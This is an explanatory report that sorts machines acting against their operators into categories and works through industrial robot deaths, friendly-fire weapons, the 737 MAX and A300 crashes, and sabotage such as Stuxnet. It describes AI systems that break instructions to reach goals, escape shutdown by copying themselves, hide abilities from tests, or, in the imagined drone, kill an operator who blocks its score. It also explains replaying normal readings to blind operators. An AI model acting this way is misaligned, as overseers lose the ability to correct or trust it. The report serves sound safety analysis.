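# Have Machines Ever Turned Against Their Operators? Cases, the Argument from Absence, and Whether the Weaker Can Win

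## What does it mean for a machine to turn against its operator?

People say that a machine has turned against its operator when it works against the person or organisation that runs it. The phrase covers events that otherwise have little in common, such as a worn part injuring a technician, a safety rule overriding a driver, a thief taking over a program and using it against its owner, or software breaking an instruction in order to finish its task. The subject has drawn new attention since companies began to sell AI systems that keep working unattended, and some researchers fear that more capable systems of this kind could escape human control. Whether there is any precedent for that depends a good deal on which past events one counts.

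### Operators, owners and the systems they run

An operator is the person or organisation that runs a system and has the right to direct and stop it. The owner may be someone else. For example, a city can own a waterworks that a contractor runs. If a fault makes the pumps ignore the contractor's commands and ruins them, the city suffers the loss.

Much of the machinery this report covers is physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines or centrifuges, run by an industrial control system. Such a system consists of computers, sensors and actuators, which are devices such as motors or valves that turn a signal into movement. At a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a computer compares it with the level the operator has set and signals a valve to open if the tank is low. The operator watches the readings on a screen and can change the setting or work the valve by hand. But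 while she is at the screen, she knows about the tank only through the system she is supervising, so if the readings falsely show a normal level, she has no reason to step in.

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts which the UN General Assembly set up, similarly defines an agent as a computer system that plans and acts autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. Those tools can include a web browser, the means to run code, or other agents. In the simple control loop, an engineer specifies in advance which action follows each reading. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, so its operator may learn what they were only afterwards. A person who uses a rented agent to sort her email is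 its operator for that task, though the company that trained the model still owns it.

### Four questions and six categories

Four questions are enough to sort the cases. Did a person order the harm? Did the system follow its design? Did it oppose the operator to achieve an objective it was pursuing? Did it resist correction?

An objective, in this sense, is a result that a system adjusts its actions to reach. The practical test is to block one route to that result and see whether the system tries another. If a cleaning robot meets a locked door and tries the window, its objective was to get inside. If it keeps bumping against the door, its program probably contains nothing more than "move forward". A system resists correction only if it does something that defeats an attempt to stop or change it. Many machines are hard to stop merely because they are fast or heavy, and that does not count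 as resistance.

The first test is whether somebody made the system act against its operator or owner. If so, the case is a *hijacking*, even if the damage looked automatic. For example, a burglar might send a hotel's electronic locks a forged signal that shuts the night manager in his office. The burglar is the attacker, and the locks may have worked perfectly.

In *unauthorised goal pursuit*, a system breaks an instruction or limit to achieve an objective, though nobody told it to break it. For example, an AI agent told to cut a firm's storage bill and leave the archive alone might delete the archive to lower the bill. In a *takeover*, a system gains lasting power over its operators, who can no longer regain control. For example, the program that runs an island's power station might copy itself to computers that nobody there can reach, leaving islanders who depend on the electricity unable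 to switch the program off. The two examples differ mostly in whether the operators can still correct the system, as the firm can by shutting down its agent and restoring a backup.

The remaining cases have neither an order nor an objective behind them. *Malfunction* is harm that comes from a fault or a missing safeguard and serves no objective of the system, as when a worn-out lid switch lets a dough mixer start while a cleaner has her arm in the bowl. A *conflict of authority* can occur without any fault. The system carries out its built-in rule against the operator's live commands, as when a greenhouse controller shuts the roof vents in high wind, and shuts them again each time the grower presses "open" to clear smoke. The controller is only following the rule. If a branch jammed the vents, it would send the same signal again and try nothing else. A *runaway process* is a program or network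 that spreads or acts faster than its operators can stop it, without aiming to escape them. For example, two automatic holiday replies might answer each other all night and fill a company's mail server.

| Category | Did a person order the harm? | Did the system follow its design? | Was the opposition a means to its objective? | Did it resist correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | No | No, or the design lacked a safeguard | No | No |
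| Conflict of authority | No | Yes | No | Yes, because the rule overrides commands |
| Hijacking | Yes | Either | No; the aim is the hijacker's | Sometimes, on the hijacker's behalf |
| Runaway process | No | Usually | No | No, but it outpaces correction |
| Unauthorised goal pursuit | No | Often disputed | Yes | Sometimes |
| Takeover | No | Either | Usually | Yes, with lasting success |

A real event can belong in more than one row. A saboteur's program may wreck the plant he aimed it at and then spread to his own, which makes it a hijacking in the first plant and a runaway process in the second. An agent may also pursue an unauthorised goal through a gap that a careless engineer left open. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives both readings of one such incident in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel says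 the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions. The two readings are compatible, because a missing safeguard explains how an agent could get out but not why it did.

The distinction also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's full brief on this point. A system that errs because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request will often improve if engineers make it more competent or repair the specific fault. Researchers call it misalignment when a capable system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Better planning can make this problem worse, because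 the system becomes better at reaching the wrong goal. Someone who mistakes goal pursuit for a malfunction is therefore likely to choose the wrong repair.

### Why no category requires a mind

None of the six categories requires a system to be conscious or to intend harm as a person does. A system's behaviour shows its objective. When a chess program gives up a bishop to win a queen, we can call the sacrifice a means to an end without a theory of the program's inner life. The same is true when an agent disregards an instruction to achieve its objective. The storage agent's case would therefore keep its place in the table even if the agent turned out to have feelings about the archive.

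People still attribute hostility to machines. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a magazine feature on computers, opens with the old fear that man-made devices might overwhelm their makers, citing the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. People who grew up on those stories have an explanation ready before they know the facts. Ordinary grammar also makes machines sound responsible, as when someone whose hand is caught in a lift door naturally says "it caught me". An accident can leave the same injury as an attack, so an investigator cannot tell from the outcome alone which took place.

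In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautions against treating every incident as evidence of "rogue AI" and notes that AI companies have an interest in hyping what their systems can do. He sees such incidents as an alignment problem, in which the system achieves its given objective in a way its operator did not intend. That description is closer to goal pursuit than to malfunction. Thickstun says a more extreme scenario, in which AI rapidly grows more capable until people can no longer control it, has not happened.

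### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Two men who knew the computers of their day had a version of this argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. One was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the widespread view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere and change its course.

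Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights would have best matched the won games, and played on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors, but not the new weights or the strategy that came out of them.

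Wiener's case did not rest on machine cleverness. He accepted that people may in principle come to understand any element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A working brake does not help a driver who learns of a wall only after the car has reached it. To correct a machine, its operator needs information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because they send back no sense of where his limbs are. In his industrial example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, and it produces a policy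 that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He concluded that people who start a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they desire.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the author of a famous checkers program that learned in this way, replied that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that "it does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out that has not gone in, apart from an occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or believing that human will is an illusion. He held to this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither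 a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found an earlier paper of Wiener's level-headed on the whole, in contrast to the one of 1960, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's is about whether anyone can stop it in time. Both claims can be true of the bottle factory, where every bottle follows from the owner's instruction, by rules a programmer wrote, and the owner still goes bankrupt.

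Wiener and Samuel would therefore accept different evidence. A case supports Wiener if the machine worked as its makers built it, did something its operator did not want, and kept running because the operator understood too late. Runaway processes fit that description best, and some conflicts of authority fit it too. A long record of operators catching their machines in time, even as the machines grew faster, would weaken his position. Only a much stranger case would undermine Samuel's position, namely an act that cannot be traced to a person's instruction, to something derived from that instruction by specified rules, or to a fault. A hijacking clearly supports Samuel, because the machine is still following a person's instructions.

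What would count as evidence against Samuel's claim depends on what "specified" covers. That was easier to say in 1960 than it is now, because the developers of a modern AI model choose its training data and training procedure, and the model learns its behaviour from them without anyone writing down the resulting rules. If "specified" covers whatever training produces, no incident could contradict the claim, and we could learn little about incidents from it. If it covers only what a person wrote or had in mind, an agent that pursues a goal no developer assigned is evidence against the claim. The second reading is more useful, and it still doesn't require the machine to have a will.

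### Loss of control

Wiener's concern about correction is close to what AI researchers and governments now call loss of control. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarising its September 2026 brief, applies the term wherever people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Without the words "autonomous AI", the definition also fits older machinery. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, thinks people could lose control of a system when three things coincide: its goal is misaligned, it is able enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings give it the opportunity. In its preliminary report in July, the panel had already argued that the risk grows as people give systems more agency, and that current oversight deals poorly with models that hide their abilities or behave differently once they detect a test.

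Loss of control can occur in several of the six categories but is not the same as any of them. In a runaway process, it lasts as long as the process outruns its operators. In a takeover, it is irreversible. A hijacking usually doesn't count as loss of control, because another person has the control that the operator lost.

The word "reliably" matters because one successful shutdown does not show that people could repeat it, nor does one failure show that control is gone for good. Many people use "loss of control" more loosely, for single episodes. The Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, speaks of "loss of control events" that are already happening, and some of the episodes he has in mind ended when people intervened.

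Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that some definitions of loss of control include failures of present-day systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Apollo, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, therefore reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and compared these by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. From this comparison, it distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction, which makes it narrower than takeover, since people could permanently lose power over a system and survive. Apollo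 also uses "malfunction" more broadly than the table above, counting misalignment as one kind and calling the rest "pure malfunctions".

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The panel declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

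## Have robots, weapons and autopilots acted against the people running them?

Robots, weapons and autopilots have killed the people running them, and some kept working against their operators' attempts to intervene. Nearly all of the well-known cases are malfunctions. Three airliner crashes are better described as conflicts of authority, because a built-in rule overrode the pilots' commands. No machine in these cases harmed anyone as a means to an objective. The one famous story of a machine doing so involves a simulated drone, but nobody ran the test it describes.

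### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in an automated warehouse, where one-ton vehicles on rubber wheels ran between the racks and moved parts on and off the shelves with mechanical arms. In January 1979 Williams went up to the third level to investigate a malfunction in the storage system, and one of the vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him, according to Sullivan (1987) in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*. Sullivan, a judge of the Michigan Court of Appeals, dates the death to 26 January, though most accounts give the 25th. Layne (2023) reports in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the robot kept working and nobody found the body for half an hour.

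Accounts differ on what had gone wrong in the warehouse that day. In the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was too slow and Williams had gone in to fetch a part himself. In other accounts, the inventory readings were false. In both versions, he was in the robot's path because it was not working properly. His family claimed that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near.

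The family sued Litton, which had built the system. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault, then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had failed to send Williams to the training Litton provided and had let him into the racks with the lock-out system off. (A lock-out keeps a machine from running while somebody is inside it.) The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim. Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, reasoned that the family had sued Litton for its own active fault, and that Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Ford's conduct had contributed to the death. Levin called the vehicle a "malfunctioning robotic machine", and the dispute was over which company had left out a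 safeguard, so the case counts as a malfunction in the sense used here, whoever was to blame.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but he jumped over the barrier and apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes what is probably the same death, without naming the man. In that account, a repairman climbed a safety fence while a robot was running, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine.

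People often call Urada the first person killed by a robot, although Williams had died more than two years earlier. Urada's death also counts as a malfunction, of the kind where a safeguard exists but has a gap. Workers were protected only if they came in through the gate rather than over the top of the barrier.

### The death that officials called the first

A third man also has a claim, at least on paper, to be the first person killed by a robot. On 21 July 1984 a die-casting operator in Michigan entered the area around a working robot, possibly to clean up scrap metal. He was 34, had 15 years' experience in die casting, and had finished a week's training on the robot about a month before. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole. He died five days later.

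*Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), published by CDC, the federal public health agency, called a 1984 death the "first documented case of a robot-related fatality in the United States". It qualified the claim as "based on information available to NIOSH", CDC's institute for research on workplace safety. NIOSH knew of the death because a county coroner had reported it through a voluntary alert scheme. The case over Williams's death went through the Michigan courts, and NIOSH may never have learned of it that way.

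Definitions may also have played a part. Sanderson and his co-authors at NIOSH cited an industry definition of a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves material through variable programmed motions. That description fits a jointed arm better than a vehicle that carries castings around a warehouse. Both explanations are guesses, but the correction is not in doubt. Layne, writing at NIOSH in 2023, puts the first American robot death in 1979 and treats the 1984 case as the first that NIOSH investigated.

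In the 1984 case, investigators also recorded what the robot did after it hit the man. It stalled but kept pressing against his chest because its program had not reached the end of the path. His co-workers tried to free him with the robot's hand-held programming device, but failed. The plant's manufacturing director then freed him with a second device, fetched from another robot.

The robot kept pressing because it was stuck on one step in a list of 27, though a bystander could easily have taken the steady pressure for determination. A system with the objective of delivering a casting would have looked for a way round the obstruction. Sanderson and colleagues suggested a software routine that reverses the motion when a robot meets something unexpected. They also pointed out that the steel pole, which the company had installed as a safety device to stop erratic movements of the arm, created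 the gap in which the man died.

He had nicknamed the robot "Robby". The researchers worried that workers who treat a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to the danger.

### Why one count gives 61 deaths and another 41

NIOSH researchers have produced two seemingly contradictory totals for robot-related deaths in the United States. When it opened a centre for robotics research in October 2017, NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne later found only 41, even though his count covered two more years, to 2017. Both figures come from the same federal census of fatal injuries at work, and ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) confirms this for the earlier one.

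NIOSH's announcement did not explain how it arrived at 61, and Layne does not mention the figure, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is a difference in how the researchers searched the census, which has no specific code for robots. Layne searched the written descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read every result and kept only those in which a robot had played a part. He discarded cases where, for example, the word appeared only because the dead worker's ordinary duties included work with a robot. If the earlier researchers kept some cases of that kind, or defined robots more broadly, they would have counted more deaths.

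Other data suggest that this kind of checking can easily remove 20 cases. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 insurance claims that contained a relevant keyword and kept 1,076 after three reviewers read each one. The *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023.

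Layne also thinks he probably missed some deaths, because he did not search for words such as "manipulator" and because many of the older descriptions are short. His 41 is best read as a minimum of confirmed cases. Without the method behind the 61, nobody outside the institute can tell whether it is closer to the true number. Either figure comes to fewer than three deaths a year in the whole country, so the choice hardly matters here.

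### What the robots were doing when they hurt people

In 32 of Layne's 41 cases (78%), a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. In 34 cases (83%), the robot was fixed in place, usually in a factory, and the worker had come within its reach. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description specified the task, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

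These tasks take workers inside the fence that keeps them away from robots during normal operation. They have a reason to cross it only when something is wrong. If a worker leaves the power on, perhaps because restarting the line takes time, the robot may be waiting for a signal that he then triggers by accident. In one case Layne mentions, a worker accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck him.

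In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a 2015 death at a water-bottling company that followed the same pattern. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator tried to pull a piece of plastic off the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors, which covered the vehicle's path, could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work as designed, and the forks came down on him.

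Korean records cover injuries as well as deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators. The machinery caught or crushed part of the worker's body in 191 of them, and another 134 were collisions. About 46% of the accidents happened while the robot was operating, typically when a worker removed something from it without stopping it properly, and 43% happened during maintenance.

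Lee and his co-authors identified unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 accidents. The most common kind, with 148 cases, was entering a dangerous place. In 13 cases, somebody else had operated the robot at random. They attributed the remaining 132 accidents to unsafe conditions, which included incorrect operation, breakdowns and attempts to correct an error without a complete stop.

The researchers trace much of the "unsafe behaviour" to tight deadlines, heavy workloads and missing procedures. Their scheme has only two categories of direct cause, and a machine that pursued a goal against its operator would have been counted under one of them, so the percentages alone cannot rule out such a case. The better reason to rule it out is that ordinary industrial robots repeat a programmed cycle and cannot choose another way to reach a result. In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) likewise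 found that accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

In the newest large dataset, from Ohio, Suresh and colleagues found that robot-related injury claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. They suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. Fixed-base robots account for 87% of the claims. In nearly a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power at the time, and a similar share of the injuries came from overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robotic equipment. A headline total doesn't distinguish these cases from the rest.

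Only one of the 1,076 claims was for death benefits, while Layne counted six robot deaths in Ohio over a partly overlapping period. The difference may be because the state insurer covers about two-thirds of the workforce, and some employers insure themselves.

Mobile robots may change the pattern, because a fence gives little protection from a robot that can leave it. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022, and 23 of them involved mobile robots. So far, though, deaths have stayed fairly flat. Layne counted 19 in the first half of the period he studied and 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000.

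### Weapons that hit their own side

Unlike factory robots, which hurt people by accident, weapons are built to hurt people. In the best-known cases of a weapon hitting its own side, it had gone off course or misidentified its target, though such a hit can look like a change of allegiance.

The American submarine USS Tang was sunk by her own torpedo in the Taiwan Strait in October 1944, after an attack on a Japanese convoy. Her captain, Richard O'Kane, was on the bridge when she fired her last torpedo, which broke the surface, curved left and kept turning. O'Kane ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but the torpedo hit near the after torpedo room about 20 seconds after launch, according to the US Navy's account of its wartime submarine losses. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived, including O'Kane.

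A torpedo of that type used a gyroscope to control its rudders and hold its course. If a rudder jams or the gyroscope fails, the torpedo can run in a circle that brings it back to or near the submarine that fired it. Nobody could establish which part had failed, because the explosion destroyed the evidence. The torpedo could not tell its own submarine from a target, and nothing disarmed the warhead when it turned back. The sinking was a malfunction and probably not unique, since the only survivor of another American submarine, USS Tullibee, gave an account that points to the same cause.

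The South African gun case is less clear. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Crews can aim this type of gun by hand or let a computer aim it using radar data. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, and some headlines called the gun a robot cannon. An army spokesman said the gun had apparently jammed before it began to fire. The defence force's own inquiry, whose findings became public in early 2008, reportedly blamed a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism.

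Either a broken pin or a software error would make the shooting a malfunction. Showing that it was anything more would require evidence that the gun had selected the soldiers as targets, and neither explanation includes any.

The American Patriot air defence system did select its targets, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. Its ground-based radar and computers track objects in the sky, classify them and guide missiles against them. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men aboard. On 2 April Patriot missiles brought down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after operators mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

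In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The British board thought the Tornado's equipment for replying had probably failed. With about a minute to decide, the Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, most of which Iraq did not have.

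In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very small error rate was likely to kill somebody. The board also criticised the largely automatic operating method, which taught crews to trust the software.

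This was also a malfunction, with several safeguards missing. A person decided to fire on the Tornado, but based the decision mostly on information from the computer. Patriot is a weaker example than the torpedo of a machine turning on its operators, because the people who died were the operators' allies. Still, it shows that requiring a person's approval is a weak check when the information comes from the machine and the person has only a minute to question it.

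### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

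Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pulling on the control column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, the elevators can no longer counteract it.

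The function worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. In the two accidents it went through the following cycle:

1. A vane on the left side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It gave a reading that was far too high.
2. The aircraft had a second vane on the right, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and did not compare the two.
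3. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down, for up to about nine seconds at a time.
4. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to tilt it back, which interrupted MCAS.
5. About five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop unwanted stabiliser movement by pulling the column the other way. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because MCAS was supposed to act when a pilot was pulling the nose up. Boeing also left any description of MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

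Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. It found that the left sensor, which mechanics had fitted the day before, was off by 21 degrees. The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and continued to Jakarta. The crew of flight 610 did not know this. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft then went into its final dive.

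By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had reminded airlines of the cut-out switches. Soon after take-off, the left sensor gave an angle of about 75 degrees, while the right one gave about 15. The crew used the switches after MCAS activated a second time. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel, and they apparently restored the power to use the motor. MCAS tilted the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

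The false readings were malfunctions, but they led to a conflict of authority. MCAS followed its rule, which took no account of the two pilots fighting it. The flight recorder from the Ethiopian aircraft also provides an unusually clear test of whether MCAS had an objective. While the switches were off, the computer issued another nose-down command, and the stabiliser did not move. A system seeking to lower the nose would then have had reason to try the elevators or the engines. MCAS made no such attempt, and it had no connections that would have allowed one.

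The Lion Air crash closely fits Norbert Wiener's worry about operators who understand too late. The pilots had a switch that would have saved them, but they didn't know to use it. Before the American regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, act only once for each event, and never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counteract with the column.

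### China Airlines 140

A similar conflict between pilots and an automatic system had led to a crash 24 years earlier. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot while the mode was still active. The first officer pushed the column forward to land, while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser nose-up to keep climbing. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that this left the stabiliser close to its nose-up limit. When the captain took over and gave up the landing, the nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

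The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot at any time by pressing a button, and eventually they did, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. Pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot in this mode. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would have changed this, but China Airlines had not yet installed it.

This is another conflict of authority, and it comes closer than any of the robot or weapon cases to showing a machine with an objective. The first officer blocked one means of climbing, the elevators, and the autopilot used another, the stabiliser. Strictly applied, the test counts this as trying a second route. But engineers had programmed the response in advance. On an ordinary flight the same function moves the stabiliser to take the load off the elevators, and the autopilot had no set of alternatives to search. The crew had also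 selected the climb, even if by mistake, so the autopilot broke no instruction by pursuing it. Opposing the pilots served the autopilot's programmed aim of climbing, but the stall that killed the passengers served no aim.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel who headed the service's AI testing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve every strike. In his account, the operator sometimes refused, and the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

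The society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world reported the scenario as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, which the Air Force had never carried out, even on a computer.

If the events had been real, they would count as unauthorised goal pursuit. The imaginary drone kills a person because he is keeping it from its goal, and when its trainers teach it not to do that, it finds another way to reach the same goal. No robot, torpedo, gun or autopilot described here did both of those things. Because the events were imaginary, the story is evidence of what a knowledgeable officer feared, but it is not a case of a machine attacking its operator. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not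 need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but he relied on an argument about how such a system would pursue its points and had no incident to support it.

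## When control systems were turned on their owners, who turned them?

People turned them, in every case that investigators have explained. A contractor's former employee spilled sewage across an Australian district, and teams that probably worked for governments sabotaged a uranium plant in Iran and a refinery in Saudi Arabia. These were hijackings, because the equipment was carrying out an attacker's commands, but they still show how an owner can lose control of a plant without noticing. An AI system could in principle send the same commands.

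### How a screen can hide the state of a plant

In an industrial control system like the one at the water tank, a controller, which is a small, rugged computer close to the equipment, compares the readings and works the valve. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each command comes back to the controller as the next reading. The loop runs all day with nobody watching, so a small staff can look after a hundred sewage pumping stations remotely, using screens that display whatever the controllers send by cable or radio.

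An attacker who can rewrite a controller's program may be able to stop a pump and keep sending a signal that it is running. To discover the problem, the operator needs information that doesn't come through that controller, such as a separate alarm, a colleague standing beside the pump, or a complaint about the smell.

### Sewage in Maroochy Shire, 2000

In early 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, developed strange faults. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and the central computer lost contact with some pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss, who drew partly on court proceedings, report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that alarms meant to warn the staff never reached the computer. The equipment was new, so people first suspected the installation.

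The cause was Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the stations' radio equipment. After leaving that job, he applied for one with the local council, which turned him down. For about two months he sent commands to the pumping stations with a laptop and a radio. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* records that he at one point shut an investigator out of the network, leaving the man unable to see the system's state or control it. (MITRE is an American non-profit that catalogues methods of cyberattack.) Police stopped Boden's car that April and found the equipment inside. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

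About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and rivers and reached a local hotel. It harmed marine life and left the rivers stinking.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) calls this an insider attack. Boden had never worked for the council that owned the system, but he had an insider's knowledge of how the stations communicated. From the control room, his commands looked like repeated faults in new equipment, and it took someone monitoring the radio traffic to recognize them as an attack.

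### Stuxnet at Natanz

Security researchers discovered the program Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far from its target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges there spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes the program to the United States and Israel, as most accounts do. Neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

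In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) distinguished two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz. The earlier one interfered with the system that protects the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The program first recorded a short stretch of normal readings, then played them back in a loop during the attack, so the screens showed a healthy plant while the pressure rose. The later version sped the centrifuges up and slowed them down. Again the screens would have shown nothing wrong, though Langner points out that anyone on the plant floor who took off their ear protection could have heard the change. His account of the screens is based on the program's code, because the operators have not published their own.

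The earlier attack was much better hidden. The Langner Group argues in *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) that nobody would ever have discovered it without the cruder version that followed.

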